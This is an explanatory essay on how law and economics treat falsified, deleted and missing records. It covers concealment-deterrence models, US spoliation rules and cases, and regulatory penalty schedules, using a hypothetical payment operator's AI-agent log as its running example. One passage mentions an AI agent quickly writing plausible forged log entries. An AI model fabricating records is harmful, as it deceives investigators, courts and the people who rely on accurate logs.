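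Reducing the chance of detection by one percentage point saves a forging payment operator $40,000 if there is no added penalty for falsification, and $200,000 if the added penalty is $16 million. Suppose the operator can pay someone $1 million to rewrite the surrounding entries so well that the chance of detection falls from 20% to 10%. Forging then costs $1 million plus 10% of $20 million, or $3 million, which is again cheaper than honesty. The added penalty would have to rise to $26 million to remove that advantage, and each point of concealment would then be worth $300,000. Heavier penalties may therefore produce more careful tamperers, and $16 million is too low if forgers can buy better concealment.

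Even so, the argument concerns people who cover up despite heavy penalties, so it doesn't show that such penalties are useless. An operator deterred from falsifying its log has no forgery to hide. Sanchirico acknowledges that a penalty that deters cover-ups leaves fewer of them to hide, and that this effect may be stronger or weaker than the one the argument describes. He also accepts that punishing cover-ups helps to deter the original offence, because offenders who try to escape punishment then risk a further penalty. He would keep the penalties but rely on them less than the law does for an offence such as theft.

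### Making concealment a bad investment

Sanchirico would rather change evidentiary procedure, the rules and practices by which investigators and courts obtain evidence, so that each dollar spent on hiding an offence is less effective. Suppose an offence carries a $1 million penalty, and spending $11,000 on hiding it reduces the chance of paying that penalty by ten percentage points. The offender saves $100,000 in expected penalties. If a change in procedure cuts the reduction to one point, the same spending saves only $10,000 and is no longer worthwhile. Because the change adds no penalty for hiding an offence, it gives offenders no new reason to conceal that they did so.

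Courts and investigators already do much of this. Witnesses generally have to answer from memory, without seeing the questions in advance, while the questioner can use notes and software to check each answer against earlier ones. A liar therefore gains less from each hour of preparation. Rewards for informants, deals with prosecutors and protection for whistleblowers make accomplices less reliable. An employee who expects to need a bargaining chip may secretly keep a copy of the document his boss wants to destroy.

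Making concealment harder is not always enough, because an offender may respond by trying harder. Sanchirico gives the example of an extra witness whose testimony would raise the chance of a $100,000 penalty by ten percentage points. If $5,000 of coaching can neutralise her, questioning her mainly prompts the offender to pay for the coaching. A second copy of the log has the same weakness if it sits on a server that the operator controls. If the operator can't reach the second copy, spending money on rewriting the first achieves little.

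Using the same figures, suppose such a log gives the payment operator an 80% chance of being caught if it forges, and $1 million of careful rewriting lowers that chance only to 75%. Even if the added penalty is just $1 million, forging has an expected cost of $4.75 million, compared with $4 million for the honest log. Better procedures cost the public money, and investigators can abuse them, but prosecuting cover-ups is expensive too.

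Most of Sanchirico's article concerns people who add one layer of concealment to another. Someone who either forges a log or keeps none is choosing between two ways to conceal the same fault, and Sanchirico discusses such choices in footnote 126. If the law punishes one method and not the other, he writes, offenders will generally switch to the unpunished one. This may be beneficial if the method they give up does substantially more harm to others.

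That condition holds in the example of the thousand payments, so a heavy penalty for falsifying logs can do some good even when the penalty for lacking them is low. But that low penalty also encourages operators to go without logs when they would otherwise have handed over honest ones.

### Costly forgeries and later models

The work of forging a convincing log is itself a deterrent. Sanchirico observes that an offender has little reason to distinguish between a dollar of penalty and a dollar spent on escaping it. To stay undetected, a liar has to anticipate every check an investigator might run, which can take as long as running the checks. If a convincing forgery costs the payment operator $2 million, the added penalty in the original example can fall from $16 million to $6 million. If it costs $3.2 million, no added penalty is necessary. With an AI agent that can write plausible log entries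 in seconds, the added penalty would have to rise again.

Sanchirico's earlier *Evidence Tampering* (2004) connects this cost to the purpose of evidence. Sanchirico doubts that a clear line separates some forms of tampering from the ordinary production of evidence. He cites his earlier work on how evidence can influence conduct because the cost of presenting it depends on what happened. An operator that obtained an approval can show it at almost no cost, while one that didn't has to manufacture it. He recommends judging tampering rules more by their effect on everyday behaviour than by the accuracy of trials. By that standard, a cheap forgery may do its main damage before the payment goes out, when an operator that knows it can invent an approval later doesn't bother to get one.

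Later models mostly reinforce the doubts about relying on punishment alone. In *Controlling Avoidance*, Tabbach and Nussim compare punishing avoidance after the event with regulating it in advance, for example by taxing it. They find that advance regulation, where feasible, reduces the incentive to avoid punishment. Requiring operators to send copies of their logs to an outsider from the start would be one such regulation.

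Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, find that when offenders can avoid punishment, making it heavier doesn't necessarily deter them and may even increase crime. In an invented example, an operator could skip the approval on 30 payments, saving $60,000 each on ten of them and $20,000 each on the other 20. Investigators catch half of all skipped approvals and charge a $60,000 penalty for each one they catch, so the average penalty per skipped approval is $30,000. The operator skips only the ten that save $60,000 and comes out $300,000 ahead. For $900,000 it could buy software that fakes approvals perfectly, skip all 30 and save $1 million, but that would leave it only $100,000 ahead. If the penalty doubles, skipping approvals without the software no longer brings any gain, so the operator buys the software and skips all 30, three times as many as before.

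An average penalty of more than $100,000 for using the software would prevent this, so whoever raises the penalty for a fault should consider raising the one for falsification too. In the three-way choice with 20% detection, each extra dollar of liability requires another four dollars of added penalty. Nussim and Tabbach warn that stronger enforcement can also drive offenders to invest in avoidance. Better detection helps most when forgers can't pay to evade it. Nussim and Tabbach also find that making lawful alternatives more attractive reduces both crime and avoidance. For the payment operator, that might mean an approval process quick enough that skipping it saves very little time.

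Tabbach (2010), in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, argues by contrast that avoidance can benefit society. He concludes that if prison is the only punishment, sentences should be as long as possible, even though offenders will try to avoid them. A benefit from avoidance is more plausible for prison than for fines, because prison is expensive for the public, and offenders who spend money to stay out of it bear a cost without occupying a cell. The argument is harder to apply to forged logs, because the forger's money also pays for misleading the investigator.

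## How do courts treat records that are lost, destroyed, altered or invented?

The payment operator's penalties have so far been hypothetical, but judges have imposed real ones for spoliation for about three centuries. Spoliation is the loss, destruction or alteration of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. Besides ordering the party at fault to pay money, a judge can tell the jury to assume the missing evidence would have hurt that party, bar other evidence, or decide the case against that party.

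### From a chimney sweep's jewel to a federal rule

In *Armory v Delamirie*, a 1722 English case, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to be valued. The apprentice removed the stones while pretending to weigh them. When the boy refused an offer of three halfpence, the apprentice gave him back the empty socket. The boy sued the goldsmith. Nobody could prove what the stones were worth, so the chief justice told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel, they should value it as the finest that would fit the socket.

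American courts developed the same idea into the adverse inference, the conclusion that evidence a party failed to produce would have hurt that party. Scheindlin and Orr call it perhaps the most common remedy in federal courts for lost or destroyed evidence.

Such an inference was easy to draw against the goldsmith because his shop had the jewel and he wouldn't show it. He resembled Grossman's seller, who leaves the label off a box because it is empty. A company whose disk has failed is in a different position, but by the early 2000s several federal appeals courts allowed the inference against careless parties too. The best-known decision was *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge* (2002). Companies responded by spending heavily to keep almost everything. A rewritten Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure took effect in December 2015 to give all federal courts one standard for lost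 electronic information (Allman, 2024, *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement*).

### The rule, step by step

Suppose an unpaid supplier sues the payment operator, and the log is gone. The judge first asks whether the operator had a duty to preserve the log for this lawsuit. That duty begins when a lawsuit becomes reasonably foreseeable, which for a $4 million error is probably the day somebody notices it. If the operator deleted the log before then, Rule 37(e) doesn't apply.

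Breaking another recordkeeping law doesn't settle this first question, because such laws often serve purposes unrelated to the case. The committee that drafted the rule gave this reason in its official note, which is reproduced in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)*. But the breach can count against the operator. Gregory Joseph, in an article also called *Rule 37(e)*, points out that if a party knew of a separate duty and usually honoured it, a court may infer that the party disregarded it on purpose.

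The judge then asks whether the operator took reasonable steps to keep the log. The committee did not expect perfection, and it listed a flooded computer room, a failed cloud service and a malicious software attack as losses that a careful party might suffer. A court may still ask whether the party knew of the risk and guarded against it. A small firm may choose a cheaper way to preserve records if it works nearly as well.

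The judge next asks whether anyone can restore or replace the information. If a backup contains the same entries, the inquiry ends and the judge should order nothing further.

If the log is permanently lost and its loss has damaged the supplier's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". She might stop the operator from using certain evidence, or let both sides tell the jury how the log disappeared.

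The judge may impose the severe sanctions only if she finds that the operator acted with "intent to deprive" the supplier of the log's use in the lawsuit. She may then presume that the log was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss a claim, or enter a default judgment, which is a ruling against a defendant without a trial. The supplier doesn't have to prove separately that the loss hurt its case, because someone who hides evidence gives good reason to think it mattered. Even then, the judge may choose a milder sanction. The committee advises in the Federal Judicial Center's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* that "the remedy should fit the wrong".

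These limits don't protect an operator that still has the log at trial and fails to present it, which is the modern situation closest to the goldsmith's. A judge can then give the jury a traditional missing-evidence instruction without finding any intent to deprive the other party of it.

### Why carelessness no longer supports the inference

The committee required intent because a careless loss is weak evidence of what the lost material contained. A person who destroys a document to keep it out of court probably thinks it would hurt him. Someone who loses a document through negligence may have lost one that would have helped him, so a jury told to assume the worst could decide the case wrongly.

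In the example of the thousand misdirected payments, 190 operators had no log, and 63% of them were at fault. Suppose that disk failures account for some of the missing logs and affect 7% of all operators, whether or not they were at fault. That makes 21 operators at fault and 49 who were not, so the chance of fault after a disk failure is 30%, the same as before anyone asked for a log. Among the other 120 operators without logs, the chance rises to 82.5%. If the judge can tell the two groups apart, separating them protects the operators whose disks failed and strengthens the inference against the rest.

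In *Gregory v. State of Montana*, Judge Collins (2024) had to decide how to treat a loss of evidence that was worse than ordinary carelessness. A state surveillance camera had recorded a struggle between a probation officer and Carrie Gregory, who said the officer had fractured her elbow. Gregory's lawyer asked for the footage four days later. The official responsible assumed the system kept recordings for 30 days, but it kept them for 17. He planned to copy the footage onto a CD, but the burner's power cord was missing, so he filmed the playback on his phone. The copy was too poor to make out. He then bought a new cord, but the files were too large for a CD. By the time he tried a flash drive, the system had deleted the footage.

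The trial judge found this reckless, though not grossly negligent or wilful. He told the jury to treat it as established that the officer had used excessive force, and the jury awarded Gregory $75,000. The appeals court reversed the verdict and ordered a new trial on that claim, holding that recklessness can't support a sanction that severe. Delaware's state courts have a different version of the rule, which, according to Delaware Litigation, also allows an adverse inference when the loss was reckless.

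In a more recent case, a court imposed a light sanction for lost email. Minerva26's *Why Every Litigator Should Read Staggers v. Medtronic* (2026) describes a whistleblower suit against Medtronic, a medical device company. The suit paused for more than five years while the company moved its email archive to a new system. When lawyers later ran broad searches, they found that the email of 20 employees had wholly or partly disappeared. Medtronic had put more than 300 people's records on hold within weeks of receiving the suit, but it added some employees years late and missed one, William Paul Harris, because its lawyers confused him with a Paul T. Harris. The company recovered about 124,000 of one director's 189,000 lost emails from colleagues' mailboxes. The judge held that this didn't replace the missing email, since many thousands of messages were still lost, but he found no intent to deprive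 the whistleblowers of the evidence. Medtronic had to pay legal fees, and the whistleblowers may argue to the jury about the loss.

A careless loss sometimes goes unpunished. In *Cretacci v. Hare*, as summarised by eDiscovery Law, a plaintiff harmed by the loss of a video asked only for a default judgment. The court couldn't grant one because it found no intent, and it imposed no lesser sanction because the plaintiff hadn't requested any.

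### Los Angeles rewrites its reports

The Central District of California's *Garcia v. City of Los Angeles* (2026) concerns altered and invented records. Los Angeles sends sanitation workers and police to clear homeless encampments, and inspectors document the cleanups in hazard reports and checklists. In July 2019, several people and the group Ktown for All sued the city, alleging that it was unconstitutionally seizing and destroying homeless people's belongings. They asked for the cleanup records, including drafts and the metadata showing when someone created or changed each file.

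In April 2021, a magistrate judge ordered the city to produce the records. The plaintiffs then found signs of tampering, and in May 2022 Judge Dale Fischer appointed a neutral forensic examiner to use metadata to determine when the city had created or altered documents. The parties filed the examiner's final report in February 2025.

The examiner studied 144 cleanups. According to the plaintiffs' summary, which the judge relied on, spoliation or other discovery abuses had affected over 90% of them. After the lawsuit began, city employees had modified or created 64% of the hazard reports, 65% of the posting surveys (another kind of cleanup record) and 47% of the checklists. The city objected to how the plaintiffs presented the figures but didn't challenge the underlying data.

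In the summary, a "modified" report was one that an inspector wrote around the time of the cleanup and someone changed after the city learned that the specific cleanup was relevant to the lawsuit. A "fabricated" document was one that didn't exist until after that point. For 29 cleanups, the plaintiffs could compare the original with the version the city produced. Employees had reworded reports to describe items as biohazards, or property as surrendered or dangerous, and had added accounts of the procedures followed. According to the plaintiffs, employees also changed the number of photographs in some reports to match the number the city had handed over.

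The city admitted spoliation but denied any intent to deprive the plaintiffs of evidence. It blamed "error-filled record keeping during the pandemic", when cleanups were increasing and dozens of inspectors were new, and said that staff had been checking reports for accuracy and catching up on overdue ones. It added that it had produced almost 750,000 pages and that some of the changes didn't help its case.

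Judge Fischer rejected this because poor recordkeeping couldn't explain material changes made after the lawsuit had started. Even if the changes were corrections, she reasoned, the city should not have made them then. The city's chief inspector had testified that he knew such documents might be used in litigation. The judge treated the timing as strong circumstantial evidence of bad faith, especially given the kinds of changes made, and found that the city had intended to deprive the plaintiffs of evidence.

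Her answer to the "corrections" defence matters for anyone keeping an AI log. An operator that discovers a wrong timestamp after a supplier has sued may need to tell the court the right time. It can do so safely by keeping the original entry unchanged and adding a dated correction. Overwriting the entry destroys evidence of what the log showed when the dispute began, even if the new time is accurate.

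The city proposed that the judge simply exclude the tainted documents. She concluded that this would hurt the plaintiffs further, and on 11 February 2026 she ordered default. The court will therefore accept the complaint's properly pleaded factual allegations as true, except for the amount of damages, which she left for later proceedings along with any injunction.

Besides falsifying reports, the city had withheld relevant documents in violation of a court order, and an earlier, lighter sanction hadn't changed its behaviour. We therefore can't tell from this case whether the altered reports alone would have led to default.

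### Deleting evidence without forging any

Courts can punish deletion as severely as forgery. eDiscovery Today's *A Default Judgment Should Be Entered in the Case, Says Court* covers *Little & Gorgeous v. Wild Tribe*, a trademark case in Texas. One defendant, Alyssa Trinidad, admitted that she "periodically" cleaned her phone and had set it to delete messages after 30 days, and she went on losing messages after the suit began. The judge found that the defendants had deleted messages to cover up the alleged infringement and had admitted committing perjury to justify it. In March 2026 he recommended a default judgment against Trinidad. Nobody had forged a message, but because of the perjury, the case isn't purely an example of how courts treat deletion.

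*Jones v. Riot Hospitality*, an employment case, is similar. According to Sidley, the plaintiff deleted text messages and coordinated with witnesses who did the same, and in 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of her case. The defendants caught the deletions because she seemed to have abruptly stopped writing to people she had been messaging almost daily.

Deliberate destruction doesn't always bring severe sanctions. In *Doubleline v. Odebrecht* (2021), investors sued the construction group Odebrecht, which had tracked bribes in a secret accounting system. eDiscovery Law reports that the defendants intentionally destroyed the encryption keys needed to open the system. The court let the jury hear about this but refused to order an adverse inference, because the investors hadn't shown by clear and convincing evidence that the defendants did this to keep the information out of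 the lawsuit.

Allman explains that the reason for the destruction matters more than whether it was deliberate. This leaves a gap in the rule. If the payment operator's manager deliberately deleted a log only to hide a bribe from the tax authorities, a supplier who later needed that log might get no adverse inference.

At the other extreme, a judge may infer intent from a long failure to act. Morgan Lewis' *Illinois Federal Court Sanctions Insurer for Failing to Preserve Documents* (2026) describes an insurer that left automatic deletion running for over ten years while it fought a policyholder over opioid lawsuits. The judge held that this was worse than gross negligence, because the insurer knew what it needed to keep and repeatedly chose not to stop the deletions. He ordered the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the insurer, but refused to strike out its defences,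 because enough evidence remained for the policyholder to argue its case.

### Does intent matter more than alteration?

The cases suggest that the severest sanctions depend more on why a party tampered with evidence than on whether it deleted or rewrote it. The table adds three cases: *FTC v. Vyera* (2021), an antitrust suit against a drug company; *CAT3 v. Black Lineage* (2016), a trademark dispute; and *NICbyte v. Startop* (2026), a Delaware loan dispute.

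| Case | What happened to the records | Intent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Staggers* | Emails expired during a long pause | Not found | Fees; argument to the jury |
| *Gregory* | A system deleted video automatically | Ruled out | Appeals court overturned the severe sanction |
| *Doubleline* | Defendants destroyed encryption keys | Not proved | Jury may hear about it |
| *Vyera* | An executive deleted texts and wiped a phone | Found | Company can't use his testimony or documents |
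| Opioid insurer | Automatic deletion ran for ten years | Found | Adverse inference; fees |
| *Jones* | Plaintiff deleted texts | Found | Dismissal |
| *Little & Gorgeous* | Defendants deleted messages and lied | Admitted | Default recommended |
| *CAT3* | Plaintiffs altered emails | Found | Plaintiffs can't use their versions; costs and fees |
| *NICbyte* | Parties deleted messages, forged documents and lied | Found | Adverse inferences; fees |
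| *Garcia* | City altered, invented and withheld reports | Found | Default |

The three parties that were not found to have acted intentionally avoided severe sanctions. Among those that did act intentionally, sanctions for both deletion and falsification ranged from limits on evidence to default judgment, so alteration alone does not reliably lead to the harshest sanction.

Ten cases that lawyers thought worth writing about are not a fair sample, so this is weak evidence. The first comparison also partly reflects the law itself, since Rule 37(e) forbids the most severe sanctions without intent. The comparison among intentional wrongdoers is more informative. In those cases, the judges seem to have looked mainly at how much trustworthy evidence remained. The opioid insurer's opponent could still argue its case, whereas the judge in Los Angeles had no confidence that the plaintiffs had seen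 the true facts.

Alteration still matters because it makes intent easier to prove. A failed disk can plausibly explain a missing log, but not an approval time that has moved from after the transfer to before it. A judge would normally have to infer intent from circumstances such as timing and selective preservation, and a forger who rewrites only the damaging entries after a lawsuit begins provides evidence of both.

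Falsification also makes a judge doubt evidence that nobody tampered with. In *Metricolor LLC v. L Oreal USA, Inc* (2025), Metricolor had fabricated, withheld and deleted evidence in its trade secrets suit against L'Oreal. The trial judge found that its conduct "cast doubt on the veracity and integrity of all evidence in this case", and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal. If the payment operator forges one approval, the supplier can challenge the credibility of the other 999 entries. That challenge would be easier to answer if the operator had simply lost ten entries.

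### When the original survives

Rule 37(e) covers information that is "lost", a word that fits a wiped log better than a rewritten one. If an employee changes the approval time in the main log and an investigator finds the true time in a backup, the backup restores the information, so a judge reading the rule literally could not punish the forgery under it. The word fits an invented approval even less well, because no true record ever existed.

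The problem arose in *CAT3* within weeks after the new rule took effect. The plaintiffs owned a website called SLAMXHYPE and accused the defendants of trading on its name. They produced emails with addresses ending in "slamxhype.com" or "thecollective.com". According to Midpage's *Cat3, LLC v. Black Lineage*, the defendants' forensic expert recovered deleted versions of the same emails with addresses ending in "ecko.com" and concluded that someone had replaced the originals before handing over the copies.

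The judge held that the rule applied anyway. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Federal Court Offers Clues* interprets this to mean that courts will treat manipulated information as lost. The judge barred the plaintiffs from relying on their forged versions and made them pay costs and legal fees. He neither dismissed the lawsuit nor ordered an adverse inference, because he thought either might obstruct legitimate claims.

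He also relied on his inherent authority, the power of a court to punish abuse of its own proceedings without a specific rule. Gibbons Law Alert called this "somewhat controversial" at the time, since the drafting committee had said the new rule ruled this out. In *Gregory*, Collins agreed with the committee that a judge can't use inherent authority to avoid the intent requirement where Rule 37(e) covers both the loss and the sanction.

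That reasoning leaves inherent authority available where the rule doesn't apply. If the original survives or the document was invented, a judge can conclude that nothing was lost and use that authority to punish the attempt to deceive the court. The later *Metricolor* decision supports the same view. The Ninth Circuit held that any failure to rely on Rule 37(e) was harmless because the company had also withheld and fabricated evidence. It upheld the dismissal under Rule 37, inherent authority "or both". The decision isn't binding precedent, so the question remains open. A judge can also use Rule 37(b) against a party that disobeys an order to produce documents, as Judge Fischer did in Los Angeles.

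If other courts adopt this reading, the rule written for lost data will protect the payment operator with a broken disk but not the forger with a surviving backup. That result is sensible, but it comes from gaps in the rule, not from a stated policy of treating forgery as worse than loss.

English courts have no special rule for lost electronic files and still use the chimney sweep's case. Regan (2015), in *Strange but true*, wrote that litigators could invoke it wherever potentially revealing evidence has been "lost", in disputes from phone hacking to professional negligence. For forgery, English judges ask whether a fair trial is still possible, so they don't need to decide whether an altered file is "lost". In *Arrow Nominees v Blackledge* (2000), the Court of Appeal struck out a shareholder's petition because the man behind it had forged letters and kept lying about them, even though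 the forgeries had been exposed. The plaintiffs in *CAT3*, by contrast, kept their claims.

### Can an altered log still serve as evidence?

A party that falsifies a log may also lose the ability to use it as evidence. American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that its content is true. A written approval is hearsay if the operator uses it to prove that a manager approved the payment. Businesses can usually get such documents admitted under the business records exception. The record must have been made around the time of the event, come from someone with knowledge of it, and be of a kind that the business regularly makes and keeps. The other side can still have the record excluded by showing that the circumstances make it untrustworthy.

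The business records exception to the hearsay rule assumes that people keep routine records accurately because their business depends on them. An employee who writes an approval six months late, after a supplier has sued, is preparing a defence. His entry wasn't made near the time of the event, as the exception requires, and the supplier can easily argue that it is untrustworthy. The same is true of an old entry that he rewrites for the lawsuit.

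The Los Angeles plaintiffs made this argument when the city offered to have its reports excluded. They said the reports no longer qualified as business records, so the city was offering to give up evidence it couldn't have used anyway. They also warned that exclusion would let city employees describe the cleanups however they liked, with few documents to contradict them. Judge Fischer rejected the city's offer without deciding the hearsay point.

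Software, not a person, writes much of an AI agent's log. Federal courts have generally held that a purely automatic entry is not hearsay, because no person made a statement. The party offering it must authenticate it by showing that the log is what the party claims and that the system produces accurate results. A payment log contains both automatic entries, such as the transfer time recorded by the bank's software, and human statements, such as a manager's typed reason for approving the payment. If an employee can edit both, the operator can no longer rely on the system's accuracy to show that the times are correct, or on office routine to show that the approvals are reliable.

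A supplier can usually still use the operator's log against the operator, because the hearsay rule doesn't exclude an opposing party's own statements. Falsification therefore hurts the operator most when the rest of the log would have helped it. An operator with 999 honest entries showing careful checks may lose the benefit of all of them because of one forged approval.

### What does losing the case cost a forger?

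Even a default judgment may cost the payment operator no more than an honest log would have. If an honest log would prove the $4 million fault, the operator owes $4 million whether it produces that log or is caught tampering, though getting caught adds legal fees. With a 20% chance of discovery, a forged log costs only $800,000 on average before fees.

The same sanction deters deletion much better. If the supplier notices a missing log 90% of the time and the judge always finds intent, wiping the log costs the operator $3.6 million on average. Even if the judge found intent in only half of those cases and ordered nothing in the rest, the average would be $1.8 million, more than twice the cost of forging. Because default is the heaviest sanction for both deletion and forgery, courts recreate the problem of equal penalties, where the operator does best by choosing the tampering that is harder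 to detect.

Default judgment mainly deters parties that expected to win. Suppose an undetected forgery always wins the case and a detected one always loses it. With a 20% chance of discovery, the operator gains from forging whenever its chance of losing an honest trial is above 20%. A careful operator with a strong defence has good reason not to forge, but one that knows its real log will lose it the case risks little by forging. Deterring that operator requires a penalty beyond losing the case, such as a regulator's fine or a criminal sentence.

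## What do regulators in finance and transport charge for each?

Under most US penalty schedules for finance and transport records, the penalty is higher for a false record than for a missing one. The difference is often small, and truck drivers can face the same penalty for a false log as for a missing one.

In practice, however, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, imposed $2.3 billion in penalties from late 2021 to early 2025 on firms that had failed to keep employees' messages. Audit firms that regulators caught altering or inventing their audit papers paid far less.

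### Prison terms for auditors and taxpayers

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded papers about its client Enron. The Act added section 1519 to the federal criminal code. Under the U.S. Code's *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*, anyone who knowingly alters, destroys, conceals or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal matter can go to prison for up to 20 years. According to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation that was either under way or contemplated. An employee who changes an approval time because he expects a regulator to call next month could therefore be guilty even if no investigation has begun.

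Section 1520, from the same Act, deals with missing records. Auditors of public companies must keep their working papers for at least five years, and an auditor who knowingly and wilfully fails to do so faces up to 10 years in prison, half the maximum for falsifying records under section 1519. But section 1520 applies only to auditors, while section 1519 applies to everyone, and most businesses that never made a record commit no crime under either.

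Few defendants get close to 20 years. John Yates, a Florida fishing captain, had his crew throw undersized fish overboard and replace them with bigger ones after an inspector had measured the catch. A court convicted him under section 1519 and sentenced him to 30 days. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2015 because fish aren't used to record information. Prosecutors rarely use the section. TRAC, a research centre that tracks federal cases, had counted 12 prosecutions for fiscal year 2025 as of March, about halfway through the year. That figure may leave out cases in which section 1519 was a secondary charge.

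Tax law allows a cleaner comparison because both penalties apply to anyone who must file a return. A person who wilfully fails to file one, or to keep required records, commits a misdemeanour under section 7203 of the tax code and faces up to a year in prison. A person who signs a return he knows is materially false commits a felony under section 7206 and faces up to three years. A general sentencing statute raises the tax code's fines from $25,000 to $100,000 for the misdemeanour and from $100,000 to $250,000 for the felony.

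The Supreme Court relied on a similar distinction in *Spies v. United States* (1943). Spies had neither filed a return nor paid his tax, and the government wanted to convict him of tax evasion, a more serious crime than failing to file or pay. The Court held that deliberately doing nothing was not enough for evasion. The government also had to show a positive act, such as making false entries, keeping a second set of books or destroying records.

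Civil tax penalties depend more on intent. Someone who files late without a good excuse owes 5% of the unpaid tax for each month, up to 25%. If the failure to file is fraudulent, the rate rises to 15% a month, up to 75%. The penalty for fraud on a filed return is also 75% of the tax evaded. A taxpayer who fails to file in order to cheat can therefore owe as much as one who files a false return. Courts have similarly sometimes punished deliberate deletion as heavily as forgery.

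The SEC's civil penalties have a wider gap. When Congress created the present scale in 1990, it allowed up to $50,000 for each violation by a firm, and up to $250,000 if the violation involved fraud or deliberate or reckless disregard of a rule. For individuals, the amounts were $5,000 and $50,000. Inflation adjustments have since more than doubled these amounts, but the higher maximum is still five times the lower one for firms and ten times for individuals. A firm that deliberately keeps no records can also face the higher amount, because it is disregarding a rule.

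A ratio of five is just enough for the payment operator in the earlier example, where investigators caught one forged log in five and the operator was certain to pay for a gap it admitted. A ratio of three would be enough only if investigators caught at least one forgery in three, and a ratio of two only if they caught at least half.

### Ten days without a truck log

Truck drivers record their hours so that inspectors can check whether they have been driving for too long. J. J. Keller's *Appendix B to Part 386* (2026) reproduces the federal penalty schedule as of July 2026. A company that fails to prepare or keep a required record, or whose record is incomplete, inaccurate or false, owes up to $1,584 for each day the violation continues, to a maximum of $15,846. A company that knowingly falsifies, destroys or changes a record owes up to $15,846 if doing so misrepresents a breach of some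 other rule, such as the limit on driving hours.

Both penalties are capped at $15,846. On the first day, a knowingly falsified log can cost ten times as much as a missing one. After ten days the missing log can cost $15,840, and on the eleventh day it reaches the cap. According to the Federal Register, regulators amended the paragraph on poor records in May 2025 to remove a mistaken reference to drug-testing rules, but did not change the amounts.

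Suppose a driver exceeds the limit by more than three hours, which the schedule calls "egregious" and for which regulators may charge the maximum.

| What the trucking company does | Most it can owe | Average if regulators catch one forgery in five |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over the honest log | $19,246 for the driving | $19,246 |
| Has no log, and nobody can prove the hours | $15,846 | $15,846 or less |
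| Falsifies the log | $35,092 for the driving and the falsification, if caught | About $7,000 |

At these maximum penalties, a company pays less by falsifying its log than by keeping an honest one, unless regulators catch at least 55% of false logs. A company with no log also pays less than one with an honest log, whatever the detection rate.

Regulators have other ways to put pressure on a trucking company. They can often prove a driver's hours from fuel receipts and toll records, and then fine a company without a log for the excess driving as well. Bad records can also contribute to an "unsatisfactory" safety rating. If a company keeps operating after regulators have put it out of service for such a rating, they can fine it up to $34,116 a day, and more if it carries hazardous goods.

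Elsewhere the schedule makes no distinction. One provision on commercial records sets the same range, $1,365 to $10,269, for failing to make a record, destroying it or falsifying it. Refusing to let an inspector see a record costs the same as not having one, so a company with a damaging log can withhold it and owe no more than if it had lost it. The amounts also don't seem to follow from any general view of how bad falsification is. A broker who estimates the cost of a household move before signing an agreement with a mover owes at least $15,846, which is the most a trucking company can owe for knowingly falsifying a driver's hours.

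### When a pilot's logbook is wrong

In aviation, the main penalty for falsifying records is the loss of a licence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) forbids intentionally false entries in the records that pilots and mechanics must keep, and it usually revokes the certificate of anyone who makes one. A pilot generally has to wait a year before applying for a new certificate, and then has to qualify again. The FAA must show that the entry was false, that it mattered, and that the person knew it was false.

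A missing entry may not break any rule. Pilots have to log only the training and experience they use to show that they are qualified. A pilot who forgets to log two hours simply can't count them. A mechanic, however, must write up a repair before approving the aircraft for return to service. If someone leaves out a required entry by mistake, the FAA can fine him or suspend his certificate, but since 2015 its policy has been to deal with most honest mistakes through counselling or extra training.

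This arrangement penalizes a missing record without anyone having to detect it. The pilot can't count unlogged hours, and the aircraft stays on the ground. To get credit for hours, the pilot must log real ones or invent them, and if the FAA catches him inventing them, he loses the licence he was trying to get or keep. A payment operator would face a similar penalty if its bank refused every transfer without a logged approval. The operator would then have little reason to switch off logging, but it would still have a reason to forge approvals.

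| Record | Penalty for lacking it | Penalty for falsifying it | How many times heavier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit papers of public companies | Up to 10 years in prison | Up to 20 years, if done to obstruct a federal matter | 2 |
| Tax returns and records, criminal | Up to 1 year | Up to 3 years for a false return | 3 |
| Tax returns, civil | Up to 25% of the unpaid tax, or 75% if fraudulent | 75% of the tax evaded | 3, or 1 if both are fraudulent |
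| Securities firms' records (1990 amounts) | Up to $50,000 per violation, or $250,000 if deliberate or reckless | Up to $250,000 per violation | 5, or 1 if both are deliberate |
| Truck drivers' logs | Up to $1,584 a day, to a maximum of $15,846 | Up to $15,846 | 10 on the first day, 1 from the eleventh |
| Pilots' logbooks | Loss of credit for the hours | Usually loss of the licence | No common unit |

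Section 1519 and the truck schedule both set the same maximum penalty for knowingly destroying a record as for falsifying one. Under either, the manager who wiped the payment log after the investigator called would face the same maximum as the employee who invented an approval. Lawmakers have generally been more willing to set different penalties for honest and deliberate failures than for hiding and forging records.

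### $2.3 billion for messages nobody kept

Securities firms have to keep their business communications so that regulators can read them later. But many bankers and brokers discussed business on WhatsApp or by text from their own phones, and their employers kept no copies. The industry calls these messages "off-channel communications". In December 2021 JPMorgan agreed to pay the SEC $125 million for failing to keep them, and in September 2022 eight other banking groups, including Goldman Sachs and Citigroup, each agreed to pay the same amount.

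The SEC (2026) puts the total since fiscal year 2022 at 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties, or about $24 million per action. SIFMA, a trade group for securities firms, counts over 100 firms and $2.2 billion, according to Gibson Dunn. On one day in August 2024, the SEC announced settlements with 26 firms for nearly $400 million (Stark, Druehl and DeNault, *SEC Continues Focus on Off-Channel Communications*, 2024). Those penalties ranged from $400,000 to $50 million per firm (BCLP, *SEC Enforcement Sweep Regarding Off-Channel Communications Net 26 More Settlements*, 2024).

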